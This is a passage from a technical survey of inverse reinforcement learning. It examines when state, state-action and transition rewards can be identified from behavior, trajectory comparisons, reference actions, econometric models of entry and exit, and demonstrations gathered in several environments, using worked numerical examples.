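| Second pair, old kernel | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second pair, new kernel | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

In the first pair, whose old kernel appeared in the previous section, action b is more likely than a to lead to state 1 under both kernels, so no state-only reward makes the optimal action change. But suppose state 1 gives a reward of 1, action b has a penalty of 0.2 at state 0, and γ = 0.9. Under the old kernel, b raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.4, which is enough to outweigh the penalty. Under the new kernel, it raises the chance by only 0.1, so the agent should choose a. A learner restricted to r(s) can't represent this change in the optimal action.

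In the second pair, with γ = 0.8, changing the kernel never changes which actions are optimal, even for state-action rewards. Under the new kernel, the choice of action has 20% less influence on the next state. The agent is also more likely to stay in its current state, which makes the difference in value between the two states 25% larger under any policy. These two effects cancel exactly. With a transition reward, the best action can still change. Suppose action b at state 0 earns 1.1 if it leads to state 1 and −0.9 if it doesn't, and every other reward is 0. The average reward for b is 0.1 under the old kernel and −0.1 under the new one, so the best action at state 0 changes from b to a.

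Batra proves that such cancellations are common for state-action rewards. With 16 states and 4 actions, a kernel has 960 free numbers, and any kernel whose probabilities are all positive has a 240-dimensional family of equivalent kernels around it. For transition rewards, no kernels are equivalent if every state has at least two actions. If a state has only one action, its next-state probabilities can change and leave the kernel equivalent only if extra reward for visiting that state would never alter the best action anywhere. Room A in the three-state example doesn't meet this condition, because extra reward for visiting it affects the choice of lever.

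The proof for transition rewards picks outcome rewards that average 0 under one kernel and 1 under the other. Skalse and colleagues use the same method to build a wrong reward that fits the training data. Because outcome rewards can be chosen this way, a transition reward can respond to any change in an action's outcomes, but a learner can also get that response wrong. Batra's results concern exact optimal actions for every possible reward, which no real data set contains, so they describe what each form of reward can express, not what anyone could learn.

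### Comparing trajectories

Comparisons between trajectories supply information that behavior lacks. Suppose we show someone recordings of two fishing trips from the same harbor, one that ended with full nets and one with empty nets, and ask which went better for the skipper. A rater who judges by the first skipper's rewards will almost always choose the full nets, while one who judges by the second skipper's will choose each about half the time. We can therefore distinguish the two skippers by asking this question repeatedly, even though their decisions looked the same.

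The usual model of such answers says that a rater who compares trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂ prefers the second with probability

exp(βG₂) / ( exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂) )

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons would leave open, both for this model and for raters who never make mistakes. They distinguish full trajectories, which begin in one of the environment's starting states and go on forever, from fragments, which can begin anywhere and have any length.

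| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scale and rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments much more |
| Error-free comparisons of full trajectories | At least shaping as above, scale and rewards for unreachable transitions |
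| Preferences between lotteries over full trajectories | Shaping as above, scale and rewards for unreachable transitions |

The result for noisy comparisons of fragments is the strongest. Its short proof uses a comparison between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the rater prefers the step with probability p, the step's reward must be (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)). The weakness is that few raters could say whether one second of driving is better than nothing. If they compare only fragments of equal length, adding the same number to every reward changes none of their answers, so that constant stays unknown. If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards is unknown too.

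Full trajectories are more natural to judge, and the ambiguity they leave in the reward is mostly harmless, because the remaining shaping changes no optimal policy under any kernel with the same γ. The learned reward will therefore transfer if the new kernel uses only transitions that were reachable in training. This includes the example of the robot that moves from the slippery floor to the dry one, where behavior alone did not determine even the direction.

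Trajectory comparisons also help a learner that uses r(s,a). Skalse and colleagues say in an appendix that redistribution disappears with r(s,a), and that policies and trajectory comparisons then leave the same ambiguity in the reward. This is true in deterministic environments but not always when transitions are random. Absorbed shaping combines potential shaping with redistribution, and the combination can be written as r(s,a) even when neither part can. It preserves the average return of every action but changes the returns of individual trajectories, so raters can detect it.

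On the slippery grid, for example, raters can't detect shaping only if all the possible outcomes of each action have the same potential. The outcomes overlap enough to link all the cells, so the potential must be constant. With 16 cells and 4 actions, noisy comparisons of full trajectories would identify a state-action reward up to a constant, while behavior would leave 16 free parameters.

None of this helps with transitions that never occur. In the three-state example, no recording shows lever a leading to room B, so the reward for that transition remains undetermined. If the lever failed once in a hundred pulls, the recordings would eventually include that transition, and raters could judge it directly.

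Answers from raters who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about the reward than answers from raters who never do. Mistakes become rarer as the difference in return grows, so their frequency measures the difference, while error-free answers give only an order. Suppose that in a one-step task the agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble with equal chances of 3 and 0. Error-free raters will rank the outcomes 3, 1, 0, but they would give the same ranking if the best outcome were worth only 1.5. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so the agent can't tell from the ranking whether to take it, even in the training environment.

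With limited data, noisy comparisons have a similar problem when the differences are large. At β = 1, a rater would choose a trip with empty nets over one with full nets about twice in a billion comparisons. A thousand comparisons would show that full nets are much better but couldn't distinguish a gap of 20 from a gap of 15. The size of the gap matters because it determines whether a trip is worthwhile at given odds. To measure the gap, we would need comparisons with outcomes of intermediate value.

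### When raters judge decisions

All these results assume that people judge a trajectory by the rewards in it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox et al., 2023) argues that people may instead judge it by regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. A rater who judges by regret doesn't blame the skipper for empty nets if going out was the right decision.

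The regret of a decision is V(s) − Q(s,a), the negative of the advantage, with both values computed for an agent that acts optimally. If raters compare regret but the learner treats their choices as comparisons of returns, it will learn the advantage. The redistribution problem then recurs, because Q averages over next states. Two trips that follow from the same decision have the same regret, so a rater is equally likely to prefer the one with full nets or the one with empty nets, even if the skipper's income depends on the catch.

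The learned function makes an agent repeat the old policy under any transition kernel, as does the advantage that the first version of AIRL returns. At even odds, going out has an advantage of 0 and staying in has an advantage of −1. An agent with these advantages as its rewards will still go out every morning if the fish move away and a trip becomes worth −7.

A designer can look for this by showing raters pairs of trajectories with the same decisions but different luck. If the raters consistently prefer the luckier one, they are taking outcomes into account. An even split is harder to interpret, because it could mean that they are judging only the decisions or that the outcomes don't matter to them. It may help to ask raters separately how well the skipper chose and how well things turned out.

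### Text generation

For a language model that writes text without using tools, r(s,a), r(s') and r(s,a,s') can express exactly the same rewards. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the same text with that token added. The old text and the chosen token can both be recovered from the new text. Each action has only one possible outcome, so reward can't be moved between outcomes while keeping the same average. The rule for adding a token also doesn't change between training and deployment.

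Behavior leaves open how to divide the credit within a response. If raters compare complete responses to the same prompt and nothing is discounted, their answers depend only on each response's total reward. A reward of 1 at the end is then equivalent to a reward of 0.25 for each of four reasoning steps. The two differ by potential shaping, with a potential of zero at both the prompt and the end of the response. The same responses are optimal under both, although one reward may be easier to learn from. The difference can matter if a length limit cuts a response off, because the potential at the cutoff then stays in the total.

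The regret objection is also much weaker here. A rater may approve of a reasoning step because it makes a correct answer more likely, and so report a change in value instead of a reward. But when each action has one fixed outcome, the advantage equals the true reward plus potential shaping with Φ = V. Optimizing the advantage therefore leads to the same responses as optimizing the true reward, as long as actions still extend the text in the same way.

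Tools change this because when a model calls a search engine, the next state includes whatever the search returns, and the probabilities of different results depend on a system that may change after training. State-only and state-action rewards no longer avoid the problem, because the state contains the whole history and so they can also depend on the search result. Suppose half the searches in training return a useful page and half return an error. A state-only reward can give 1 to the text after either result, or 11 to the text with the useful page and −9 to the text with the error. The model searches equally often under both rewards. It also chooses the same tokens after each result, since every token it could write next comes with the same state reward. If the search engine improves, a search will be worth different amounts under the two rewards.

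## Keeping action costs by adding structure

Several reward forms lie between r(s), which can't represent the warehouse worker's pain, and an unrestricted r(s,a), which her behavior doesn't determine. Each restricts how the reward can depend on the action so that the data can separate action costs from state rewards, but relies on an assumption that may be false.

### Measured costs

Sometimes a designer can measure what an action costs. A power meter shows how much energy a robot's motor uses, and a road operator knows the toll on each bridge. If the measured cost is c(s,a), the reward is r(s) − c(s,a), and only r(s) is unknown. Cao and colleagues' formula then gives, for any two actions a and b at state s,

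λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) + c(s,a) − c(s,b) = γ Σₛ' [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] v(s')

These are the equations for a state-only reward, except that the left side adjusts the observed preferences to account for the action costs. The solution is therefore unique under the same condition on the kernel as for r(s).

In the stiff-lever example, lever a leads to room A, which is better than room B by 2, but pulling it costs 3. The agent's preference for a over b is 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2. Adding back the cost gives 1.8, and dividing by 0.9 gives 2, so the learner correctly infers how much better A is. After the swap, it predicts a preference of −1.8 − 3 = −4.8, which is also correct. The designer can also replace one agent's action costs with another's. For example, a warehouse robot could combine the worker's state rewards with its own energy costs.

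A meter measures cost in joules, but the scale of rewards inferred from choices depends on λ, which the learner has to guess. If the reward is state-only, a wrong guess multiplies every reward by the same factor and leaves the best policy unchanged, but when a cost of fixed size is included, a wrong guess changes the balance between costs and rewards. Suppose the agent pulls the stiff lever 23% of the time, which gives a log ratio of −1.2. If λ = 1, the corrected preference is −1.2 + 3 = 1.8, and room A is better by 2. If λ = 3, it is −3.6 + 3 = −0.6, and room B is better by 0.67. If a motor later pulls the lever at no cost, a learner that assumed λ = 1 goes to A, and one that assumed λ = 3 goes to B.

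A designer who doesn't know the right weight can try to estimate it. If the cost is w·e(s,a), where e is the meter reading and w is the unknown weight, then dividing by λ makes w/λ one more unknown in a linear system. The three-state example has only one equation, which isn't enough to find it. An environment with 16 states and 4 actions gives 48 equations for 15 differences in value and the weight. This is usually enough, unless the cost works like a toll for entering the next state. For example, we couldn't learn how much weight the driver of the perfectly efficient electric car gives to energy, however long we watched her.

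Transport researchers routinely estimate such weights. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews models in which a route's value is a weighted sum of travel time, price, turns and other attributes, plus a random shock. Travelers' choices determine each weight only relative to the size of the shocks. But the ratio of the time weight to the price weight doesn't depend on that size, and it gives the amount a traveler would pay to save an hour. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can also absorb things that aren't preferences, such as congestion or a road that the traveler couldn't use. Such a reward may reproduce current routes and still mispredict the effect of a new toll or a closure.

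A meter that records only part of the action cost causes a smaller version of the state-only error. If the meter records 2.5 of the stiff lever's 3 units, the learner attributes the other 0.5 to the rooms, and its predicted preference for lever a after the swap is too high by 1.

### One cost per action

If no meter is available, we can assume that each action has an unknown cost or benefit that is the same everywhere:

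r(s,a) = r(s) + u(a)

The equations for this form and the two-junction example below come from no published source, but they follow directly from Cao and colleagues' formula. Putting the additive reward into it and comparing two actions at the same state gives

λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = u(a) − u(b) + γ Σₛ' [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] v(s')

The right side depends only on differences. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 3 unknown differences between actions and 15 between state values, so there are 48 equations for 18 unknowns. That leaves 30 equations for testing whether the additive form is right.

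Even with many equations, the solution is not unique if there is a non-constant v for which the difference in expected next value between each pair of actions is the same in every state. The action terms could then absorb those differences without changing the behavior.

The four-by-four grid with walls has no such v. In the top left corner, "up" and "left" both leave the robot where it is, so its preference between them equals u(up) − u(left). The top right corner gives u(up) − u(right) in the same way, and the bottom left corner gives u(down) − u(left). These three corners determine all the differences between actions, and the fourth serves as a check. Subtracting these differences leaves a state-only problem. The collisions with the walls link all the cells, so the data identify the whole reward up to a constant.

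In the three-state example, the observer has one equation for two unknowns, the difference between the levers and the difference between the rooms. A second junction can supply the missing equation. Suppose that at junction J, lever a leads to room A and lever b to room B, while at junction K, lever a leads to B and lever b to A. Each room has a single exit, which leads to either junction with equal probability, so the difference in value between the rooms is just the difference in their rewards. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the preferences for a over b are

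at J: [u(a) − u(b)] + 0.9 × [r(A) − r(B)]

at K: [u(a) − u(b)] − 0.9 × [r(A) − r(B)]

The difference between the levers is half the sum of the two preferences, and the difference between the rooms is half the difference between the two preferences, divided by 0.9.

| Preference for a at J | Preference for a at K | u(a) − u(b) | r(A) − r(B) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −1.8 | 0 | 2 | The agent prefers room A |
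| 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | The agent likes pulling lever a |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.67 | Both |

An observer who watches only junction J sees the agent pull lever a 86% of the time in all three cases. At K, she would see it pull lever a 14%, 86% or 65% of the time. Junction K is in effect a rewired copy of J, so the training environment already contains the change that caused trouble before. (The reward level of the junctions relative to the rooms stays unknown, because the agent still alternates between them.)

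The additive form fails when an action costs more in some places than in others. Suppose the two rooms are equally good, and lever a moves smoothly at J but is stiff at K, where pulling it costs 3. The preferences are 0 at J and −3 at K. The learner estimates that lever a costs 1.5 everywhere and that room A is better by 1.67. If someone then rewires J to match K, the learner predicts that the agent will pull lever a there 5% of the time, but the correct figure is 50%. The learner can't detect the error from this data, because two equations in two unknowns always have a solution here. A third junction where both levers lead to the same room would usually reveal it, because the additive form predicts a preference of exactly −1.5 there.

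With enough spare equations, we can let the action costs vary a little between states. If the 16 states fall into two types of terrain, each with its own action costs, there are 6 + 15 = 21 unknowns for 48 equations. If every state has its own action costs, there are 48 + 15 = 63 unknowns, and the reward is again an unrestricted r(s,a), with 15 free numbers in addition to the constant.

### A reference action

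Economists usually fix the reward of one reference action in each state instead, often the action of doing nothing, and leave the rewards of all other actions unrestricted. Magnac and Thesmar analyzed this assumption for economic models in 2002, and Geng and colleagues introduced it to IRL in 2020 with Deep PQR, a neural-network method.

An unrestricted state-action reward has one free number for each state, and the reference actions supply one restriction for each state. Kang gives a proof that these restrictions are enough. Call the reference action a₀ and set its reward to zero. Its Q value then consists only of the discounted value of the next state. Since λ log π(a₀|s) = Q(s,a₀) − V(s), we have

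V(s) = −λ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a₀) V(s')

The only unknown is V. The equation has the same form as the one for the value of an agent that always takes the reference action and receives −λ log π(a₀|s) at each step, so it has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Once V is known, Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward for every other action. The states need not be linked, and the transitions can be random.

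But a unique answer can still be wrong. In the three-state example, rooms A and B each have only one action, which leads back to S, so those return actions have to serve as references. Setting their rewards to zero gives V(A) = V(B) = 0.9·V(S), so the rooms are equally valuable and the whole preference of 1.8 has to come from the lever rewards. If we also fix the reward for lever b at −0.9, we get the action explanation. If we instead set the return actions to +1 and −1, and lever b to 0, we get the state explanation. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, so which one we get depends on the reference values we choose.

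How wrong the learned reward is depends on what the reference action is really worth. Suppose its true reward is g(s), and let h(s) be the true return from taking the reference action forever:

h(s) = g(s) + γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a₀) h(s')

A learner that sets the reference rewards to zero recovers the true reward plus absorbed shaping with potential h. For the reference action, this sum is g(s) + γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a₀) h(s') − h(s) = 0. If g, the reference action's true reward, is the same in every state, then h is constant and the shaping only shifts the reward by a constant. The learner therefore needs the reference action's true reward to be the same in every state, but not to be zero. Standing still can violate this assumption, because even if it uses no energy anywhere, people will mind a robot standing in a doorway more than one standing in an empty hall.

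This explains why descriptions of the assumption differ so much. Kang calls it "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it "far from innocuous". Every entropy-regularized policy fits some reward that is zero for the reference actions, so the assumption rules out no behavior in the training environment. But a learner that chose the wrong zeros can predict the wrong behavior under a new transition kernel, which is the danger Rawat and Rust have in mind.

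### What survives a wrong reference value

Economists mostly use an estimated reward to predict how people or firms would react to a change, such as a subsidy. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) examines firms that decide whether to enter or leave a market. A firm pays an entry cost when it opens and a fixed cost in every period it is active, and it receives a scrap value when it closes, for instance from selling its land. The usual data don't separate these three amounts. Most studies therefore set the scrap value to zero, and others set the fixed cost to zero.

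One of their examples is a hotel. With invented numbers, it costs 100 to open and 5 per period to run, its land sells for 80, and γ = 0.9. A model with a scrap value of zero fits the same behavior with an entry cost of 20 and a fixed cost of 13. The entry cost is lower by the 80 that the owner will get back from selling the land. The fixed cost is higher by 8 because waiting a period to sell the land reduces its present value by (1 − 0.9) × 80.

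If the government pays 10 to every new hotel, the true and fitted models predict the same behavior, since both add 10 to the same decision. If the government cuts entry costs by 25%, the real saving is 25, but the fitted model uses 5.

The fitted model does worse when land prices start to move differently. Suppose the hotel earns 10 per period before fixed costs. While land prices are steady, the owner should close now, because an immediate sale brings 80 and staying open one more period before selling is worth 10 − 5 + 0.9 × 80 = 77. The fitted model also predicts this, because 10 − 13 is negative. If land prices start to rise by 10% per period, waiting is worth 10 − 5 + 0.9 × 88 = 84.2, so the owner should stay open. The fitted model still subtracts at least 13 and predicts that she will close. Its fixed cost has absorbed a shaping term, with the scrap value as the potential and the old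 price movements as the training kernel. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show that the data don't determine the effect of such a change. In their simulations, setting a term to zero for convenience can reverse the sign of a predicted effect.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives the conditions under which predictions are identified for a much wider range of changes. A prediction is identified if every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction.

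| Change to the problem | Does the predicted behavior survive a wrong reference value? |
|---|---|
| Add a known amount to some rewards | Yes |
| Remove an action | Yes, with further conditions if some states disappear too |
| Cut some costs by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Give one group the rewards of another | Only in special cases |
| Change the transition kernel | Generally not |

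This pattern arises because the learned reward has absorbed shaping. If the transition kernel stays the same, the shaping remains harmless when we add a known amount to the reward or remove an action. But cutting only some of the rewards by a percentage also shrinks part of the shaping, so the shaping terms no longer cancel.

These results concern predicted behavior. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that predicting how much better or worse off people will be requires more assumptions, so a model can correctly predict how a firm will respond to a change and still be wrong about how much the firm will gain or lose from it.

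Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested the issue on farmland in the United States, where owners decide whether to plant crops and pay a cost when they change the use of a field. An earlier study had set some of these switching costs to zero. They used land sale prices as a separate measure of V and rejected the zeros. The two versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted effects in opposite directions for a higher cost of replanting, such as a fertilizer tax would cause.

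Land prices determined the state-action reward because knowing V leaves no free numbers in it. Restricting the formula for the reward can also help. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions about more volatile markets, or markets with a different long-run average, follow from the data once we accept the reward formula each study assumed. Like the additive form above, that formula restricts the reward by assumption, and the assumption can be wrong in the same way.

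Without such data or a credible formula, a researcher can report the range of predictions that the data and assumptions allow. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, develops methods for calculating this range. In the three-state example, suppose other evidence shows that room A is better than room B by 1.5 to 2. After the swap, the agent should then pull lever a between 14% and 29% of the time, so we know that b is the better lever even though we still don't know the exact reward.

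Recent IRL work has made the reference assumption more flexible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) replaces the single reference action with a weighted average. The designer chooses weights μ(a|s) and a function g(s), and requires

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

The method trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions, which gives log π, and then uses regression to solve a linear equation for values. Each choice of μ and g yields exactly one reward. The method doesn't need a single reference action, so it also works when there are many actions or when the demonstrator rarely takes the obvious reference action. In simulations, it recovered rewards more accurately than Deep PQR.

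Equal weights with g = 0 select the action explanation in the three-state example, so a more flexible formula still needs a correct g. The most useful weights are the demonstrator's own action frequencies. With these weights, g(s) is the average reward the demonstrator earns in state s, and a separate record can supply it, such as the results of similar patients under standard care. In the three-state example, a record of how much the agent enjoyed each room would replace the zeros in g with +1 and −1.

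The same paper proves that the choice of g does not affect how two policies compare under the training kernel and discount factor. Even log π, the reward that makes an agent repeat its old policy everywhere, ranks the two policies correctly under those conditions. The choice matters when the kernel or the discount factor changes.

Adversarial methods can also use reference values. *Identification Boundary*, part of the documentation for the econirl software package, describes a 2026 variant of AIRL by Lee, Sudhir and Wang. The variant sets the reward of one action to zero, and also the rewards in a state that the agent never leaves. It can then recover rewards that depend on the action, provided that the rewards set to zero really are zero.

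### Restrictions learned from data

The forms described so far require a person to state what is known about action costs. Two other methods are designed to learn a suitable restriction during training.

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, observe that absorbed shaping needs information about the next state. Their method, DARL, is therefore designed to keep that information out of the reward. One neural network encodes the state and another encodes the action. The discriminator, which plays the same role as in AIRL, receives only the two codes. Another network is trained to predict the next state from the codes, while the encoders are trained to make its predictions worse. This reduces the mutual information between the codes and the next state, which measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other.

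DARL also keeps discriminators from earlier in training and combines them into the final reward, because a late discriminator may no longer score poor behavior accurately. AIRL addresses the same problem by reusing samples from earlier rounds.

DARL assumes that the demonstrator's preferences depend on features that are of little use in predicting the next state, although Luo and colleagues say it needs no assumption about the reward. This assumption fits the clerk's choice between a polite and a rude refusal, because the action code can keep the tone without helping to predict the next state. It fits torque less well, because the torque a motor applies largely determines where the arm goes. An encoder that removes information about the next state must also remove much of the information about torque, so a real action cost may be lost along with the shaping.

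The three-state example shows the conflict at its most extreme. At S, the lever determines the next room, and from either room the next state is always S. A deterministic encoder whose codes carried no information about the next state would have to give every state and action the same code, leaving the discriminator nothing to learn from. In practice, training balances fitting the demonstrations against hiding the next state, and the weight on each goal influences the learned reward.

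The theorem behind the method gives an upper bound on the mutual information if the prediction network is accurate enough. It doesn't show that the learned reward is correct or that it contains little shaping. A code that reveals the next state only once in a thousand steps can carry at most about 0.01 bits, but the reward attached to it can be as large as the network allows. DARL's higher scores on four simulated robot tasks therefore don't guarantee similar results on other tasks.

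Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, restrict the state instead of the action. They train on demonstrations from at least two related tasks. A shared encoder compresses each state into an abstract state, and a separate decoder for each task reconstructs the original. The reward depends only on the abstract state. Training adjusts the reward until the learning agent visits each abstract state about as often as the demonstrator does.

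Their example is a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. A different pair of legs fails in each training task, and yet another pair fails in the new task. The legs move differently in each case, but the torso moves in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso has a better chance of transferring. This form is narrower than r(s). If the demonstrator cared about the strain on its legs, a reward based on the torso could not represent that.

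Gui and Doshi say that their training makes the abstract states satisfy the linked-states condition. Merging states can create links. On the chessboard grid, for example, giving a white cell and a black cell the same abstract state would connect the two colors, though this is only safe if both cells have the same true reward. But no term in their training objective measures whether the states are linked, so the condition may not hold after training.

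Their definition of a transferable reward is also weaker than the one used so far. A learned reward meets it if an agent that optimizes that reward in a training task visits abstract states about as often as an optimal agent would in the new task. The definition doesn't cover what happens when an agent optimizes the learned reward in the new task.

In the three-state example, let the original and the swapped wiring be the two training tasks, and let each state be its own abstract state. Suppose the true rewards are −5 in S, +5.5 in A and +3.5 in B. Rewards of +5 in S, −3.5 in A and −5.5 in B explain the behavior in both training tasks just as well, because the agent spends every second step in S whatever it does. In the new task, the agent can also stay in S. Under the true reward it does so on fewer than 1% of its visits, so it divides its time among the states almost exactly as in training.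 The learned reward therefore counts as transferable, but an agent that optimizes it in the new task almost never leaves S.

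## Learning state-action rewards from several environments

In the two-junction example, junction K was a rewired copy of junction J, and comparing the agent's choices at the two separated the levers' contribution to the reward from the rooms'. This worked only because pulling a given lever carried the same penalty at both junctions. An observer who can watch the same demonstrator in two versions of a whole environment doesn't need that assumption. She compares the same action in the same state across the two versions, so r(s,a) can take any values, as long as they are the same in both.

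### The two-environment theorem

Suppose the demonstrator follows policy π under kernel T and discount factor γ, and policy π' under T' and γ'. Let v and v' be the demonstrator's values in the two environments. The formula of Cao and colleagues gives one expression for the reward from each policy. Since the reward is the same, the two expressions must be equal, and so

λ log( π(a|s) / π'(a|s) ) = γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) v(s') − γ' Σₛ' T'(s'|s,a) v'(s') − v(s) + v'(s)

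The observer can measure the left side. The right side is linear in the unknown values, with one equation for each state-action pair. Once she knows v up to a constant, she can compute the reward up to a constant from the formula.

Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues gives a condition under which this works. Consider two functions w and w' that satisfy

w(s) − γ Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) w(s') = w'(s) − γ' Σₛ' T'(s'|s,a) w'(s')

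for all states and actions. If this forces at least one of them to be constant, the two records identify the reward up to a constant. Each side of the equation is an absorbed shaping term, so the condition requires that no change to the reward, other than a constant, can pass for shaping in both environments.

With 16 states and 4 actions, one record leaves 16 numbers free. Two records give 64 equations for 32 unknown values. These equations usually determine the values up to the harmless constant, with 33 equations to spare. If the 64 equations have no solution, no single reward explains both records.

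Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit a more practical version of the condition to Rolland and co-workers, who in 2022 studied several experts with a common reward. For n states, the coefficients of w and w' form a matrix with 2n columns, and the condition holds if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. An engineer who knows both kernels can check this before recording any demonstrations.

### Before and after the swap

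In the three-state example, let u be the reward for lever a minus the reward for lever b, and let D be the reward in room A minus the reward in room B. The agent's preference for lever a is u + 0.9D under the original wiring, which equals 1.8, and u − 0.9D after the swap. If the second value is −1.8, the reward depends only on the room, and if it is still 1.8, the reward depends only on the lever. For any value in between, the two equations determine exactly how much each contributes.

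However, the two records don't identify the whole reward. The agent spends every second step in S under both wirings, so the level of S relative to the rooms stays unknown. No other second wiring would have helped, because the rank condition requires a matrix of rank 5 and the example has only four state-action pairs, and so only four rows.

A third version can show which rewards are right. Suppose the door of room A jams half the time, keeping the agent there for another step. Pulling lever a then reduces the agent's time in S, so its choice depends on the reward in S. If the true rewards are 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B, the agent pulls lever a on 89% of its visits to S. With the altered rewards of +5, −3.5 and −5.5 from the earlier example, which fit both wirings equally well, it pulls lever a on 28% of visits.

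For a state-only reward, an action that lets the agent stay in S was enough to fix the level of S. For a state-action reward, it doesn't help if staying works the same way in both wirings, because the stay action has its own unknown reward. More generally, when the discount factor doesn't change, a potential remains hidden if its expected next value is the same under both kernels for every action. The swap rules out potentials that differ between the two rooms, but it doesn't rule out a potential of 1 in both rooms and 0 in S.

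### Looking less far ahead

The second record can also come from the same kernel with a different discount factor. A less patient agent gives the room it will enter less weight relative to the lever it is pulling. At γ = 0.5, its preference for lever a is u + 0.5D instead of u + 0.9D, which again gives a second equation.

With one kernel and two discount factors, the condition in Theorem 2 becomes one we have already met. Cao and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their equation. Let m(s) = γw(s) − γ'w'(s). The equation then says that, for every action,

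w(s) − w'(s) = Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) m(s')

so m has the same expected next value whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, then m equals some constant c everywhere, and so does w − w'. Because γ and γ' differ, these two facts together make w and w' constant. If a non-constant m has the property, solving the same two equations gives a non-constant w or w', and the condition fails.

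An environment therefore identifies r(s,a) from two discount factors exactly when it identifies a state-only reward from one. In a deterministic environment, this requires all states to be linked. Adding the stay action to the three-state example is enough with two discount factors, although it was not enough with the two wirings.

Discount factors are hard to observe, but Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and co-workers that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify the discount factors along with the rewards.

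A deadline has a similar effect within a single environment. On the last step of a task, the agent considers only the immediate reward and any reward it receives at the end, while on earlier steps it also considers the rewards from later steps. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and co-workers on deterministic environments, give conditions under which this difference identifies r(s,a) up to a constant. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know the reward at the end.

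The table shows what an observer would see in the three-state example, with γ = 0.9 except where stated and no reward at the end of an episode.

| Probability of lever a | Prefers room A | Likes lever a | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Destinations swapped | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Original wiring, γ = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Original wiring, last step of an episode | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

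In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, episodes of d + 1 steps are long enough. In the three-state example with a stay action, this means two steps. But the observer has to watch many episodes because she must estimate the policy separately for each step.

### Is a constant the only acceptable ambiguity?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a state-action reward must still be identified up to a constant if it has to work under every kernel in a neighborhood of the training kernel, however small, and with any setting of the safety constraints in their model.

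Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof uses two environments, which we can picture as a corridor with n positions. In one, the first button keeps the robot where it is and the second moves it forward one position, unless it is already at the far end, where it stays. In the other, the buttons are swapped. Any reward change that is absorbed shaping in both environments must be a constant. They then use this pair to construct two kernels with the same property, arbitrarily close to the training kernel. A learned reward that is wrong by more than a constant must therefore fail under at least one of these kernels.

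Transfer to one particular kernel can require less information. After watching the agent with both wirings, we know u and D. These are enough to predict its choices if each lever slips and leads to the wrong room with any given probability.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

In 2017, Amin, Jiang and Singh studied how to choose environments for repeated inverse reinforcement learning. They kept the reward state-only and used many tasks for a different reason. Their demonstrator has no entropy bonus, so each of its choices shows which option is better but not by how much.

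Suppose an agent likes room A best and room B least, and we want to know where room C falls between them. We can offer it room C for certain, or a lever that leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. If we adjust p after each choice to halve the remaining range, ten environments locate C to within about a thousandth of the gap between A and B. According to Cao and colleagues, suitably chosen environments identify a state-only reward up to scale and a constant in this setting. These choices can't separate an action cost from a state reward, because a state-only reward assumes there are no action costs.

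Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environments from which it learns a state-action reward. The learner collects demonstrations under one kernel at a time from a fixed list. It first cycles through the whole list, because it has no estimate yet of which kernels are informative. It then repeatedly picks the kernel that is expected to give the most new information about the reward, measured by how much the optimal policy changes when the reward changes slightly. Shaping that is absorbed under a kernel doesn't change the optimal policy there, so demonstrations under that kernel contain no information about the shaping.

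After the warm-up, their guarantee says that the transfer error over the list shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to

d⋆ × d / N

where N is the total number of demonstrations, d is the number of reward parameters that the listed kernels can identify together, and d⋆ compares the randomness of the demonstrations with the information they carry. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. This matters when a list contains many near-duplicates, because a learner that keeps cycling through it wastes most of its requests.

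The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that the learner knows the demonstrator's λ, and that the warm-up takes no more than half of the demonstrations. For kernels outside the list, any part of the reward that no listed kernel reveals adds an extra error, which more demonstrations don't reduce. The level of S in the three-state example would cause this error if the list contained only the two wirings.

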